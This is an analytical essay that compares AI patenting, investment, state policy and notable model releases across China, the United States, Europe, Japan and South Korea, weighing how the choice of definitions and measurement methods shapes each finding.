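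*AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) ranks the largest holders of AI patents at each country's patent office. Five of the top ten at the Chinese office are universities. All ten at the American office are companies, but five are Japanese or South Korean: Canon, Samsung, Sony, Fujitsu and Toshiba. A count of "American" AI patents by patent office therefore includes many held by Asian companies. An earlier study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found the same contrast between large American companies and a broader Chinese mix of companies, government organisations and universities.

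Patenting in China is unevenly spread despite its broader mix of owners. In both China and the United States, the top 1% of owners have gained a growing share of AI patents, which peaked at just over half in the United States in the mid-2010s. Fang and colleagues also call Chinese AI patenting more geographically diffuse, but their figures show only that it is spreading faster than in the United States. It is still more concentrated in its original centres. They identified the ten places in each country with the most AI patents at the start of their data, then measured the share that came from everywhere else. That share doubled in China from about 13% to 26%, but has been close to 50% in the United States since 2010.

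### What counts as an AI patent

Neither the American nor the Chinese patent office has an official category for AI, so researchers have to define their own. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (2022) compares four methods on the same American patents: keyword searches, citations to scientific papers, WIPO's procedure and the US patent office's procedure. The US office's procedure uses a neural network trained on hand-labelled patents.

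Fang and colleagues used those labels to further train PatentSBERTa, a newer language model already trained on a large body of patent texts. They built a separate classifier for each of eight subfields, such as machine learning, vision, speech and planning, and held back a fifth of the labelled examples for testing. They later dropped evolutionary computation because it had too few examples.

A classifier's precision is the share of the patents it flags as AI that really are AI, and its recall is the share of all AI patents that it finds. Fang and colleagues report 97.0% precision and 91.3% recall for their classifier, compared with 40.5% and 37.5% for the US patent office's first model, from 2022. In a set of patents that includes 100 AI patents, their classifier would find about 91 and wrongly flag about 3 others, while the office's model would find 37 or 38 and wrongly flag about 55. The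 office has since updated its dataset but, according to Fang and colleagues, has not published test results for the new version.

The 97% precision will not hold for patents in general, because the test contained an unusually large share of AI patents, with about one in five examples belonging to the subfield in question. The results imply that the classifiers wrongly accepted 14 of 1,947 negative examples, or 0.7%. If a subfield made up 2% of all patents, a classifier with the same error rates would find 18 of the 20 that belong to it in a sample of 1,000, but would also wrongly flag about 7 of the other 980, giving a precision of 72%. This is still much better than the older model's test result, but a good number of the patents counted in rarer subfields may not belong there.

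Fang and colleagues applied the classifier to English versions of the abstracts and claims of Chinese patents. They checked the results indirectly, without a hand-labelled test. First, they calculated how often Chinese patents cited American AI patents, as a ratio to the rate expected from random citation. If American AI patents made up 10% of the patents available to cite but received 30% of the citations, the ratio would be 3. In every subfield, this ratio was much higher for Chinese patents the classifier flagged as AI than for other Chinese patents. The flagged patents' vocabulary was also closer to that of American AI patents. This is good evidence that the classifier separates Chinese AI patents from the rest, but it does not give an error rate.

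Fang and colleagues also use a broad definition of AI to label patents. One of their examples of a "planning" patent is a controller that uses fuzzy logic, a method for reasoning with approximate values, to cool a computer processor. Under this definition, AI patents rose from 3% of the patents granted by China's office in 2014 to 20.5% in 2023. At the American office, the share rose from 15% to 21.2%. Fang and colleagues conclude that the two countries now put similar weight on AI. The mix of subfields is also similar, and planning is the largest in both countries. American inventors moved into language processing earlier, and Chinese patenting in that field began to grow quickly only after 2020.

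*Owning the Intelligence*, which defines AI more narrowly, finds that AI makes up 9% of American applicants' patents but only 2% of Chinese applicants'. Part of this gap comes from how it counts Chinese patents overall. Its total for 2010 to 2023 is 14.7 million, while Fang and colleagues count 5.4 million invention patents, which undergo full examination. The larger total probably includes utility models, a weaker right that Chinese applicants can obtain quickly for small improvements. With the smaller total, the Chinese share would be about 4%, still less than half the American share. The two countries therefore look equally focused on AI only under a wide definition.

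The choice of definition and of counting rule also changes the size of China's lead.

| Count | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Owning the Intelligence*, 2010–2023, by applicant country | 220,463 | 80,371 | 2.7 |
| Fang and colleagues, 2010–2023, by patent office | 651,629 | 659,504 | 1.0 |
| Fang and colleagues, 2023 only, by patent office | 183,302 | 48,197 | 3.8 |
| Stanford HAI, 2024 only, apparently by patent office | 97,990 | 15,920 | 6.2 |

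From 2010 to 2023, China had almost three times as many AI patents as the United States according to one source, but the same number according to Fang and colleagues. Foreign applicants explain some of the difference. CSET reports that domestic applicants filed 90% of applications in China but only 48% in the United States. If AI patents follow those proportions, removing foreign applicants from Fang and colleagues' figures would give China a lead of about 1.9 to 1. The rest of the difference must come mainly from their wider definition of AI patents, which includes many older American patents on software and control systems. In all the sources, China now receives several times as many AI patents each year as the United States. China's patent office overtook the American one around 2020.

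### Subsidies and targets

Sceptics argue that many Chinese patents exist because the state paid for them. For years local governments refunded filing fees and paid rewards for patents, and officials judged organisations by how many patents they held. An inventor who profits just from filing has a reason to patent things that have no other use.

Dang and Motohashi (2015), in *Patent statistics*, found that patent counts at large and medium-sized Chinese industrial firms rose with R&D spending and financial results, so the counts did carry information about innovation. But local subsidy programmes had raised the counts by more than 30%. In an earlier version of the study, they distinguished between two kinds of subsidy. Refunding the filing fee led firms to submit weaker applications, and the share granted fell. Paying only for granted patents raised that share, but firms achieved this by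 narrowing their claims, which made patents easier to obtain but gave less protection against competitors.

If subsidies inflated China's count of AI patents by 30%, that would not be enough to explain its lead. Dividing China's 220,463 patents by 1.3 leaves about 170,000, still more than twice the American total. Subsidies would have had to inflate the count by about 170% to account for the whole lead. However, the 30% estimate may not apply to AI, and it excludes universities, where the pressure to file may have been stronger because few universities sell products that a patent could protect.

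Other studies disagree about how subsidies affected patent quality. *Could government lead the way* found that subsidies in Chinese provinces from 1995 to 2010 raised both the number of patents and several measures of their quality, although the effect weakened over time. Boeing, Brandt and colleagues (2024), in *The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation*, used a language model to judge the importance of patents from their abstracts, and found that average importance fell between 2000 and 2010 and has risen since. Both findings could be right if subsidies helped experienced inventors, as the provincial study suggests, while other causes lowered the national average. The two studies also measure quality differently. Since most Chinese AI patents date from after 2010, the recovery matters more here than the earlier fall.

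Tax relief creates an incentive similar to that of subsidies. In *Losses from Trade*, Wei, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied InnoCom, a programme that gives high-tech enterprises a reduced tax rate based partly on their patents. They found that it appears to have raised the number of patents and lowered their quality. Some firms that did not qualify produced weak patents to sell to firms that did. The statistics then list the buyer as the owner of an invention it did not make and does not need.

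The Chinese government came to share much of this criticism. According to China IPR (2021), a blog on Chinese intellectual property, the education and science ministries and the patent office told universities in February 2020 to stop rewarding patent applications, phase out rewards for granted patents and, where they had the resources, assess inventions before filing. CNIPA's *Notice of the China National Intellectual Property Administration* (2021) then ordered local governments to end payments that encouraged bulk filing, and set out penalties for applications that did not describe real innovations. CCPIT's *China to cancel all patent subsidies* (2021) reported that subsidies for applications were to end by June 2021 and the remaining aid before 2025. Xinhua's *China to end patent subsidies by 2025* (2022) reported that the cuts would be at least 25 percentage points a year. CNIPA also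 told officials to stop judging organisations by the number of their patents, according to Mondaq's *China to abolish all types of patent subsidy before 2025*.

Local practice changed more slowly. National Law Review describes local measures, issued after the notice, that offered money to patent agencies whose clients were granted more than 200 patents a year. The measures seemed to comply with the notice because they did not pay for applications. The reduced tax rate for high-tech enterprises also continues.

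If subsidies were the main reason for filing, Chinese AI patenting should have dropped after 2021. Worldwide AI patent grants, three-quarters of them Chinese, still rose by 8.2% in 2024, but examination often takes two years or more, so many of those patents were filed while subsidies were still available. Grants from 2025 onwards will be a better test of how much filing depended on subsidies.

### What share prices say about value

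Fang and colleagues tried to measure the value of AI patents directly, using a method that Leonid Kogan and co-authors published in 2017. When a patent office grants a patent to a listed company, investors learn something about the company's future profits. The method takes the percentage change in the share price around that date, subtracts the market's change, and multiplies the difference by the company's market value. If a company worth $200 billion gains 0.05% more than the market, the patent's estimated value is about $100 million.

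In both China and the United States, AI patents in all seven subfields were worth more on average than other patents. The gap was especially large for machine learning, planning and language processing in the United States, and for language processing, knowledge processing and vision in China. The average Chinese patent was worth less than the average American one, which Fang and colleagues attribute to China's smaller market and smaller companies. They argue that investors would not react to patents this way if Chinese firms filed them mainly to collect subsidies.

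Two problems weaken that inference. A patent that helps a company qualify for a lower tax rate also raises its future profits, so investors may welcome it even if the invention is useless. The method also assigns higher values to patents owned by larger companies. If a company's stock gains 0.05%, its patent is valued at $100 million if the company is worth $200 billion, but at $1 million if it is worth $2 billion. Very large technology companies own a disproportionate share of AI patents, and the comparison uses simple averages, so some of the AI premium may reflect who owns the patents. Comparing AI and other patents within the same company would remove this effect.

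The method also works only for listed companies, because it relies on share prices. *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a research summary from Stanford's centre on the Chinese economy (SCCEI), extends the premium to patents held by Chinese universities. Fang and colleagues, in their own summary for a general audience, write that Chinese AI patents have economic value "even when produced by non-market institutions". Some state-owned enterprises have listed shares, but universities do not, so the market evidence leaves out university patents, which sceptics doubt most.

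### Do firms use what universities patent?

Many people complain that companies rarely use Chinese universities' patents. The government's instruction to assess inventions before filing suggests that officials thought so too. Fang and colleagues looked for evidence in citations, reasoning that if a private company's patent cites a university's, the university's invention probably contained something useful.

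Fang and colleagues scored each pair of citing and cited groups. For example, they divided the share of private firms' citations that went to university patents by universities' share of all patents. They then scaled the results so that the scores for each citing group added up to 1. For AI patents, Chinese private firms had a score of 0.212 for universities and research institutes, 0.321 for state-owned enterprises and 0.467 for other private firms. Fang and colleagues add the first two scores to get 0.533 and, because this is more than 0.467, conclude that private firms are more likely to build on inventions from the state sector than on those of other private firms.

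Adding the scores in this way is misleading. If private firms cited all three groups in proportion to their patents, each group would score 0.333, and the two state groups together would score 0.667, which is more than the actual 0.533. Dividing one score by another compares the groups per patent, because the scores already adjust for the number of patents in each group. A Chinese private firm is 45% as likely to cite a given university patent as a given private one (0.212 ÷ 0.467), and 69% as likely to cite one from a state-owned enterprise.

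American universities very rarely cite company patents, with a score of 0.102 where proportional citation would give 0.5, and Fang and colleagues describe them as an "ivory tower" with little connection to industry. But American companies are 90% as likely to cite a given university patent as a given patent from another company, with scores of 0.475 for universities and 0.525 for other companies. Patent for patent, American universities therefore receive relatively more citations from companies than Chinese universities do.

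These scores support a moderate version of the sceptics' case. Chinese companies cite university patents, slightly more in AI than in other fields, so these patents shouldn't all be dismissed as worthless. But per patent, companies cite them less than half as often as private patents. Some of that gap may come from companies citing their own earlier work. Citations are also an imperfect sign of use, because patent examiners add many of them and a company may never have read the patents its application lists.

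Chinese AI patents also receive fewer citations from all sources than American ones, about 3 each compared with about 13, and 93% of the citations to Chinese patents come from other Chinese patents. Chinese patents are younger on average, which lowers their count. To allow for this, *Owning the Intelligence* and Stanford HAI estimate the share of patents still uncited at each age, counting newer patents only for the years since they appeared. A large gap remains, with 44% of Chinese patents and 19% of American ones uncited after ten years in Stanford HAI's data. Because the estimates combine older and newer patents, they cannot show whether Chinese patents have improved since the government began to withdraw subsidies.

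Subsidies cannot fully explain the low citation rate of Chinese AI patents, since South Korea's uncited share is almost as high. Language may also contribute, because inventors and examiners elsewhere find Chinese and Korean documents harder to search. *Owning the Intelligence* also cites research showing that citations, renewals and stock-market reactions often give conflicting measures of patent quality. This makes it less surprising that Chinese AI patents do well on share prices but badly on citations.

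### Software rules, secrecy and open publication

Patent law on software varies by country. The European Patent Convention excludes computer programs "as such", so applicants must show that their software solves a technical problem. In the United States, a 2014 Supreme Court ruling, *Alice v. CLS Bank*, made it harder to patent an abstract idea by running it on a computer. An inventor with a new method for ranking search results might therefore get a patent in one country and not in another. *China and U.S. Signal Openness to AI Patents in the AI Race*, an article by the American law firm Banner Witcoff, reports that the Chinese and American patent offices have both recently become more open to AI patents. Such a change can raise the number of patents granted even if people invent the same things.

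None of the studies discussed here estimates how many AI patents these differences add or remove. The American ruling does not seem to have held AI patenting back much, because AI's share of patents at the US office rose from 15% in 2014 to 21% in 2023. But that share uses Fang and colleagues' wide definition of AI, which includes hardware and control systems, and the ruling affected these less than pure software. Comparing applicants from different countries at the same office would avoid the problem of differing rules, but it would introduce another, because applicants usually file abroad only for their more valuable inventions.

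Secrecy is a greater difficulty. According to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 notable AI models in 2025 without their training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their most advanced models or how much data they used. A company that hides its training methods is unlikely to describe them in a patent, which anyone can read. Other companies publish their methods in scientific papers, which prevents competitors from patenting the same idea later and helps attract researchers. These inventions do not enter the patent count unless the company also files for a patent.

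Patent rankings are an unreliable guide to who develops the leading AI models. Google is in the top five for both patents and notable models, but IBM, which holds the most AI patents, is absent from Stanford HAI's list of the 20 leading developers of notable models in 2025. OpenAI leads that list with 19 models, yet neither it nor Alibaba is among the top 20 patent holders. Patents therefore miss some leading developers in both the United States and China. The United States produced more notable models than China that year, which suggests that patents understate American invention more. Valuing patents by citations or share prices cannot correct for this, because these methods cover only patented inventions.

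## The case that public research and state coordination shape AI invention

Chinese universities hold far more AI patents than their small share of the country's research would suggest. Researchers who study innovation systems explain such mismatches by the links between organisations. They expect a university whose staff work with companies, and whose government rewards them for it, to patent more than an equally good university that deals mainly with other universities. Guidetti and colleagues share this view and argue that governments build those links differently. They describe a Chinese government that leads firms and fosters partnerships between technology companies and older industries, and an American government that funds and encourages innovation but leaves the structure of industry to the market.

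Supporters of this view claim that firms on their own neglect some of the things invention depends on, and that a government can supply these things or persuade others to. They can believe this without believing that officials can spot good inventions.

### What a government can add

Some research is too general for any one firm to pay for. Suppose a new way of training neural networks costs $10 million to develop and is worth $50 million to the economy, spread over hundreds of companies. If the developer can capture only $5 million of that, it loses $5 million, so nobody does the work unless the state pays. Economists often apply this argument to "general-purpose technologies", such as electricity, which have uses in most industries.

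Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon (2021), in *The Evolutionary Dynamics of the Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem*, doubt that AI suffers from this problem, although their work is one of the main sources for the view that national systems matter. Large technology companies use AI in their own search engines, shops and advertising, and some also sell computing power to other AI users, so they can profit from very general research. Google had the most papers at the two leading machine-learning conferences of 2019, but American universities took the next four places, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that companies now publish more AI papers than academics do. The paper's evidence also comes from a time when neural networks were already profitable, so it cannot show who would have paid for the research of earlier decades, when few companies had a use for it. The argument for public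 funding is stronger for that earlier research than for most of what the industry does today.

Training has a similar problem. A company that trains a researcher may lose that person to a competitor, so companies prefer to hire people whose training somebody else paid for. Between 2014 and 2018, according to Jacobides and colleagues, six American companies hired 73 tenured or tenure-track professors, 23 of whom went to Google and its subsidiary DeepMind. These hires brought knowledge from publicly funded research into American firms without any ministry arranging it, but they also left fewer professors to train the next group of students.

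China's government directly expanded AI teaching. The number of undergraduate degree programmes related to AI, including robotics and data science, rose from 64 in 2016 to 510 in 2018. A student who entered a new four-year programme in 2017 would have graduated in 2021, so this growth cannot explain the rise in Chinese patenting up to 2018 that Guidetti and colleagues recorded. The expansion may have contributed to the patents filed since.

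Governments also buy AI systems, and early customers help AI developers more than they help most inventors, because people who use an AI system generate data that the developer can use to improve it. A police force that buys face recognition, or a city that buys traffic control, may give its supplier both money and records that no private customer has. Many developers can use the same records at once, so a government could share them widely, or it could create a monopoly by giving them to a single company. Jacobides and colleagues argue that loose privacy rules in the United States and, until its 2018 data protection law, in Europe allowed companies like Google to build their businesses on customers' data. This light regulation was also a government policy, and it shaped which companies became strong in AI.

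Patient finance, from investors who will wait years for a return, is harder to connect with AI. The political economists Hall and Soskice argue in *Varieties of Capitalism* (2001) that German investors can be patient because they know companies from the inside, through networks of firms and banks, while American investors rely more on published results and so push managers towards current profits. But they make exceptions for new technology firms with venture capital and for established companies with strong reputations, which together cover most of the American AI industry. Private finance in China has not been especially patient either. Chinese venture investment made up 48% of global AI funding in 2017, by the investor Kai-Fu Lee's account, while Chinese firms received a far smaller share of the world's venture capital of all kinds in 2024, though the two shares differ in scope. If patient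 money helped Chinese AI, more of it probably came from state guidance funds than from private investors.

Finally, a government can bring AI firms together with established manufacturers. A carmaker, for example, has vehicles, test tracks and driving data, and an AI firm has the engineers who can use them. But the carmaker may fear that it is handing its data to a future competitor, and the AI firm may not want to spend years adapting its software to one customer. A ministry can reduce both risks by setting common standards, paying for a joint project or naming a company to lead the work.

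### How AI firms and older industries deal with each other

Jacobides and colleagues compared these relationships in China, the United States and the EU. They drew on 37 interviews with senior executives, a review of 30 AI projects, and a survey of about 300 large companies by the consultancy BCG and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The interviewees included staff of BCG's AI business. The evidence describes in detail how companies divide the work, but mostly from the viewpoint of large firms and their advisers.

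Researchers found that technology giants in China form partnerships with established companies in many industries. The giants supply AI tools and skills, and in return get data and access to new markets. The government encouraged this by giving companies responsibility for particular fields: Baidu for autonomous driving, Alibaba for smart cities, Tencent for medical imaging, iFlytek for speech and SenseTime for face recognition. By 2019 this "national task force" had 15 members, and the government asked them to share data, algorithms and research with other firms, especially small ones.

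Such partnerships are less common in the United States, although Google's sister company Waymo worked with Fiat Chrysler on self-driving cars. More often, new companies with plenty of venture capital specialise in one industry and displace the existing firms. An American insurer is therefore more likely than a Chinese one to face competition from an AI company.

Jacobides and colleagues think Europe lacks both of these routes. It has less venture capital than the United States, and its governments intervene less in business than China's does, despite their interest in regulating AI, so established companies must take the initiative. Siemens, for example, ran competitions to find promising AI firms and built the winners' products into its own industrial software platform. Renault joined four other large companies in an alliance for "intelligent" transport. Jacobides and colleagues consider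 this approach difficult because few European companies have experience of building such alliances.

The comparison is plausible as a description but much weaker as evidence that the Chinese state caused China's rise. China's share of AI patents was already climbing sharply in the mid-2010s, before the national AI plan of July 2017 and the appointments that followed. Earlier industrial policies may have helped, but Jacobides and colleagues do not separate the policies' effects from those of China's large internet companies.

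The survey evidence is also inconclusive. Between 80% and 90% of executives in China agreed with each of the eight statements about AI that the study reports, compared with 35% to 72% in North America and 28% to 69% in the EU. For instance, 85% of those in China thought that users understood the reasons behind an AI system's recommendations. It is hard to believe that they do, since even the engineers who build such systems often cannot explain a particular output. Some of the gap probably reflects a greater readiness among executives in China to agree with survey statements.

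One of the contrasts has also reversed. In 2021, American companies gave away much of their software for building AI, while Chinese companies mostly charged for theirs. Chinese developers now publish the strongest open models, and the leading American companies keep their best ones closed. National institutions changed little in those five years, so the original difference probably had more to do with the companies' commercial positions than with institutions.

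The spending figures in this debate also need care. Jacobides and colleagues compare a European pledge of €24 billion with a Chinese target of $150 billion by 2030, as if both were public investment. Their notes on the 2017 plan give almost the same Chinese figure, $143 billion, as a target for the size of the country's AI market, which is not a commitment to spend public money.

Guidetti and colleagues extend the comparison to Japan and South Korea, which they first treat as versions of an Asian model in which both state support and competition shape how firms behave. From patent trends in AI and robotics, they conclude that Japan resembles China, where research is closely linked, and that South Korea is nearer to the United States. Japan's resemblance to China is doubtful, because Japan gives the same result as the United States when patents are grouped by applicant country. Placing South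 Korea near the United States fits poorly with spending, since the South Korean government funds more research relative to GDP than any of the other four. Guidetti and colleagues say that their results do not identify what causes the differences between countries.

### Coordinated and liberal economies

Hall and Soskice offer a more general theory of why countries invent different things. In a "liberal market economy", such as the United States, firms deal with one another mainly through contracts and competition. They hire and fire easily, raise money from investors who watch the share price, and get new technology by buying companies, licensing patents or recruiting their competitors' engineers. In a "coordinated market economy", such as Germany, firms rely more on lasting relationships with their employees, banks, suppliers and industry associations.

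Each arrangement should suit a different kind of innovation. A German machinist with a secure job and long training can suggest an improvement without worrying that it will put her out of work. Many such suggestions produce incremental innovation, the steady improvement of existing products. An American company can hire a hundred specialists for an entirely new product and dismiss them if it fails, which favours radical innovation. Hall and Soskice say software and semiconductors need radical innovation, while machine tools and engines need incremental innovation. The theory suggests that the United States should lead in new AI methods, while Germany and Japan should do better at building AI into machines they already make.

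Companies in Japan and South Korea coordinate differently from those in Germany. German companies cooperate within an industry, while Japanese companies compete fiercely within an industry but cooperate inside a *keiretsu*, a family of companies from different sectors. Hall and Soskice expect this to help technology move between sectors, for example from electronics to machinery, which would be useful for robotics.

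Hall and Soskice's theory only partly supports the case for state coordination, because the coordination it describes is mostly among firms. They think a government's main task is to get companies and other private bodies to cooperate, and they doubt that it can simply steer them. China fits neither of their two types of economy.

Their own test used European patents from 1983–84 and 1993–94, sorted into 30 fields. For each field, they subtracted its share of the world's patents from its share of a country's patents. If machine tools made up 6% of German patents but 4% of the world's, Germany would count as specialised in machine tools. The German pattern was almost the reverse of the American one in both periods, as the theory predicts.

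Later tests with more countries found less support for the prediction. *Empirical Evidence Against Varieties of Capitalism's Theory of Technological Innovation* (Taylor, 2004) used patents, citations and scientific papers from several decades and found little of the predicted pattern. The evidence for the pattern depended heavily on including the United States, an outlier, among the liberal economies. *Do 'liberal market economies' really innovate more radically than 'coordinated market economies'?* (Akkermans, Castaldi and Los, 2009) used more measures of how radical a patent is and compared countries industry by industry. It rejected the prediction as a general rule but found that it held in a substantial number of industries and for one important measure.

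Meelen, Herrmann and Faber (2017), in *Disentangling patterns of economic, technological and innovative specialization of Western economies*, suggested why the results conflict. Researchers had been testing three separate things: which industries a country exports from, which fields it patents in, and how radical its patents are. The theory explained patent fields reasonably well and exports weakly. It could hardly explain radicalness, because every field contains both radical and incremental inventions. Meelen and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that 5.75% of biotechnology patents were radical, compared with 2.76% of patents on engines and motor parts, so most patents in both fields were incremental.

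These results suggest that a country's institutions may influence whether its AI inventors work on language models or factory robots, but they provide much less evidence about who will make the breakthroughs. Taylor's point about outliers is especially relevant here because the United States is the only clearly liberal economy among the five. Whatever sets American AI apart could come from its liberal institutions or from anything else peculiar to the country, such as its size or its military research.

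### Japan's Fifth Generation project and South Korea's catch-up

Japan has tried to lead the world in AI through a state project. In 1982 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, a ten-year programme to build computers that could reason. MITI set up a central institute in Tokyo, staffed largely with researchers on loan from electronics companies such as Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC, and spent more than 50 billion yen. The project aimed to write knowledge as logical rules and build special machines with many processors to draw conclusions from those rules.

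The institute built working machines and trained a generation of Japanese computer scientists, but the companies found little they could sell. Ordinary computers had become so fast and cheap that special hardware was hard to justify, and AI research was moving away from hand-written rules towards systems that learn from data. In 1992 MITI offered the project's software free to anyone.

Hall and Soskice do not discuss this project by name, but they report that MITI's joint research projects within industries had very limited success. Their theory suggests that this was because companies that compete fiercely do not share their best ideas, so they kept their serious research in their own laboratories. MITI also bet on the wrong technology, as did American investors, who backed several companies that built special computers for rule-based AI. Most of these companies collapsed in the late 1980s.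 The US Defense Department responded to the Japanese project with its own Strategic Computing programme, which also missed its main goals for machine intelligence. Private investors could drop the idea once sales fell, while MITI's project ran its full term.

South Korea is the usual example of success. From the 1960s its government founded research institutes and a graduate school of science, the forerunner of KAIST, so that engineers could train at home. It steered bank loans to the large business groups and expected exports in return, so companies had to satisfy foreign customers to keep the government's support. In the 1980s a state electronics institute developed a digital telephone exchange with local manufacturers, and the state telephone company bought it. In the 1990s the institute and several manufacturers developed mobile network equipment using technology from the American company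 Qualcomm, and South Korea opened a commercial network in 1996.

The state's role in memory chips, South Korea's most successful export, is less clear. Samsung entered the business in 1983 largely on its own initiative, with a design licensed from the American company Micron. The government organised joint chip research among the business groups a few years later, when they had already committed to the industry.

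The most important difference between the two countries' experiences is probably how much their officials knew. Foreign companies had already shown that digital exchanges and mobile phones worked and would sell, so South Korean officials could concentrate on learning to make them, whereas Japanese officials had to guess what computing would look like ten years later. The South Korean projects also had a buyer from the start. Two cases cannot prove that state coordination works better for catching up than for leading, but the distinction matters for China. It had American companies to follow when it made its early AI policies, so its past success is weaker evidence of what the same policies can do now that Chinese developers are close to the front.

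### Whether states pick badly

Critics of state coordination see the Fifth Generation project as typical. They argue that officials risk other people's money, find it hard to abandon a plan they have announced, and judge progress by whatever they can count. Chinese patent subsidies are a good example of the last problem.

Defenders reply that private investors also pick badly most of the time, and that a fair comparison would weigh the failures of both. They add that much of what governments do for AI involves no picking, since money for doctoral students or basic research supports many approaches at once, including some that officials have never heard of. They regard rewarding volume as a flaw in the incentives that a government can correct, as China's government has tried to do.

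The first two replies are good, but they support the case for public research better than the case for choosing national champions. China's choices look sensible mainly because they were safe. iFlytek was already known for speech recognition and Baidu was already testing self-driving cars when the government put them in charge of those fields. This lowered the risk of backing a failure, but it also makes it harder to credit the state with their success. The five original fields did not include general-purpose language models, which became the centre of the industry within a few years. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers of such models, began in 2023 with money from a hedge fund. Few people anywhere foresaw the rise of these models in 2017, so Chinese planners were not unusual in missing it, but the omission shows how quickly a list of priority fields can go out of date.

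South Korea's foundation model contest narrows the field in stages so that officials do not have to pick winners early. They can then change course easily, which the officials running Japan's Fifth Generation project could not do. They still have to decide how to measure the teams, and if they rely on benchmark scores, companies will have a reason to train their models for the tests, much as Chinese firms once filed patents to collect subsidies.

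## The case that competing firms and private capital drive AI invention

Private investors know no more about the future than South Korea's officials do. Defenders of the market argue that investors as a group still choose better between AI teams, because there are many of them, each risks its own money, and one investor's mistake does not stop the others. When an AI company fails, its engineers join another. On this view, a country mainly needs to make it easy for firms to start, grow and fail.

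Advanced AI also suits companies because it is expensive to develop. A developer needs computing power, data and funders who are prepared to lose their money. In September 2025, according to Stanford HAI, OpenAI agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over five years, an average of $60 billion a year. No university could sign such a contract, and few governments would. By comparison, the US health department, the second-largest federal funder of research, committed about $48 billion to R&D in fiscal 2024.

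### Who builds the leading models

Companies on their own produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025. Companies and universities jointly produced five, universities on their own produced one, and other organisations produced two. The United States had 50 notable models, China 30 and South Korea 5, while Britain, Canada, France and Hong Kong had one each.

Stanford HAI takes these counts from Epoch AI, a research organisation whose staff choose the models by hand for their technical advances, frequent citation or historical importance. A model counts for each country where at least one of its authors worked, so a joint project can count twice. Such lists favour organisations that can afford to train large models, so they are better evidence of who builds leading systems than of who invented the ideas in them.

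OpenAI released 19 notable models, Anthropic 7 and xAI 5, and all three were less than eleven years old. Google, with 12, was the only older American company near the top. This is good evidence that new firms can overtake established ones in the United States, though the new firms rely heavily on the older ones for money and computing power.

The American field is also narrow. Those four developers released 43 of the country's 50 models. In China, Alibaba released 11, DeepSeek 4, and ByteDance, Moonshot and Z.ai 3 each, while Tsinghua University contributed to 4. The top four Chinese organisations account for no more than 22 of the country's 30 models. If competition between many developers drives invention, China has at least as much such competition as the United States.

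### What private investment includes

American AI companies attracted 23 times as much private investment as Chinese ones in 2025. The European figures in the table include Britain, and the European company count covers only the six countries with the most new firms.

| | China | United States | Europe | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $12.4 billion | $285.9 billion | $20.9 billion | $1.1 billion | $1.8 billion |
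| Private AI investment, 2013–2025 | $131.8 billion | $757.3 billion | – | $7.0 billion | $10.8 billion |
| Newly funded AI companies, 2025 | 161 | 1,953 | at least 453 | 56 | 59 |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 30 | 50 | 2 | none listed | 5 |

A few very large deals dominate the American total. Anthropic raised $13 billion in one round in September 2025, more than all Chinese AI companies raised that year, and OpenAI raised $40 billion in another. Companies in California raised $218 billion, according to The Next Web (2026), more than three-quarters of the national total. Firms in Ohio have the same patent law, federal research agencies and stock market as firms in California, so national institutions cannot fully explain California's share. California has an unusual concentration of investors and engineers, and its courts refuse to enforce most contracts that stop employees from joining a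 competitor.

The investment figures cover venture capital and similar private deals in AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. They leave out what established companies spend on AI from their own profits, which is how Google and Alibaba pay for most of their work. They also leave out Chinese government guidance funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, more than all private investment in Chinese AI from 2013 to 2025.

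Adding the two Chinese sums gives about $316 billion, which would cut the long-run American lead from almost 6 to 1 to about 2.4 to 1. The periods do not match, so this is only a rough correction. The lead would still be larger in 2025. If guidance funds put $18 billion into AI that year, about a tenth of their estimated total, American companies would have received nine times as much as Chinese ones.

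Venture capital does not easily explain Europe's record in AI. European AI companies raised more private money than Chinese ones in 2025, and Britain alone had more newly funded AI companies than China. Yet Europe produced two notable models and China produced thirty. Guidance funds may explain some of this gap, but the profits of large internet companies probably explain more. Europe lacks companies like Alibaba, which did not need a venture fund to build its models.

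### How far Chinese models trail

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many tests. In data up to early 2026, Chinese models reached the same level seven months later on average, with gaps of four to fourteen months. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026.

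The most recent comparison gives a shorter lag. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared each open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, with the first publicly available closed model to match its score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, had since raised the top score to 368.

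That lag depends on the release date used. It is 64 days if counted to November, when Moonshot published the model's weights. It is 52 days if counted to October 23, when the company released the model through its own service, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Raschka also notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private. If American companies hold back more than Chinese ones, the true lag is longer.

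The lag is also longer in some skills. For *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers had Kimi K3, the previous Moonshot model, attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, whereas the American models did so about 20 times.

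The American lead of three to eight months looks small given that the United States has 23 times China's private investment. One reason is that following costs less than leading, because a follower knows what works and can learn from published methods and the leader's product. American investors are also paying for data centres that serve customers, which don't raise a model's score. But in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, Luong (2026) credits Chinese developers with their own advances in model architecture and says that publishing their models lets them innovate close to the frontier with limited computing power.

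Those limits come partly from the US government, which has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The American lead is therefore not purely a result of better-funded or more inventive firms, and nobody knows how large it would be if Chinese companies could buy all the chips they wanted.

### Why Europe lags

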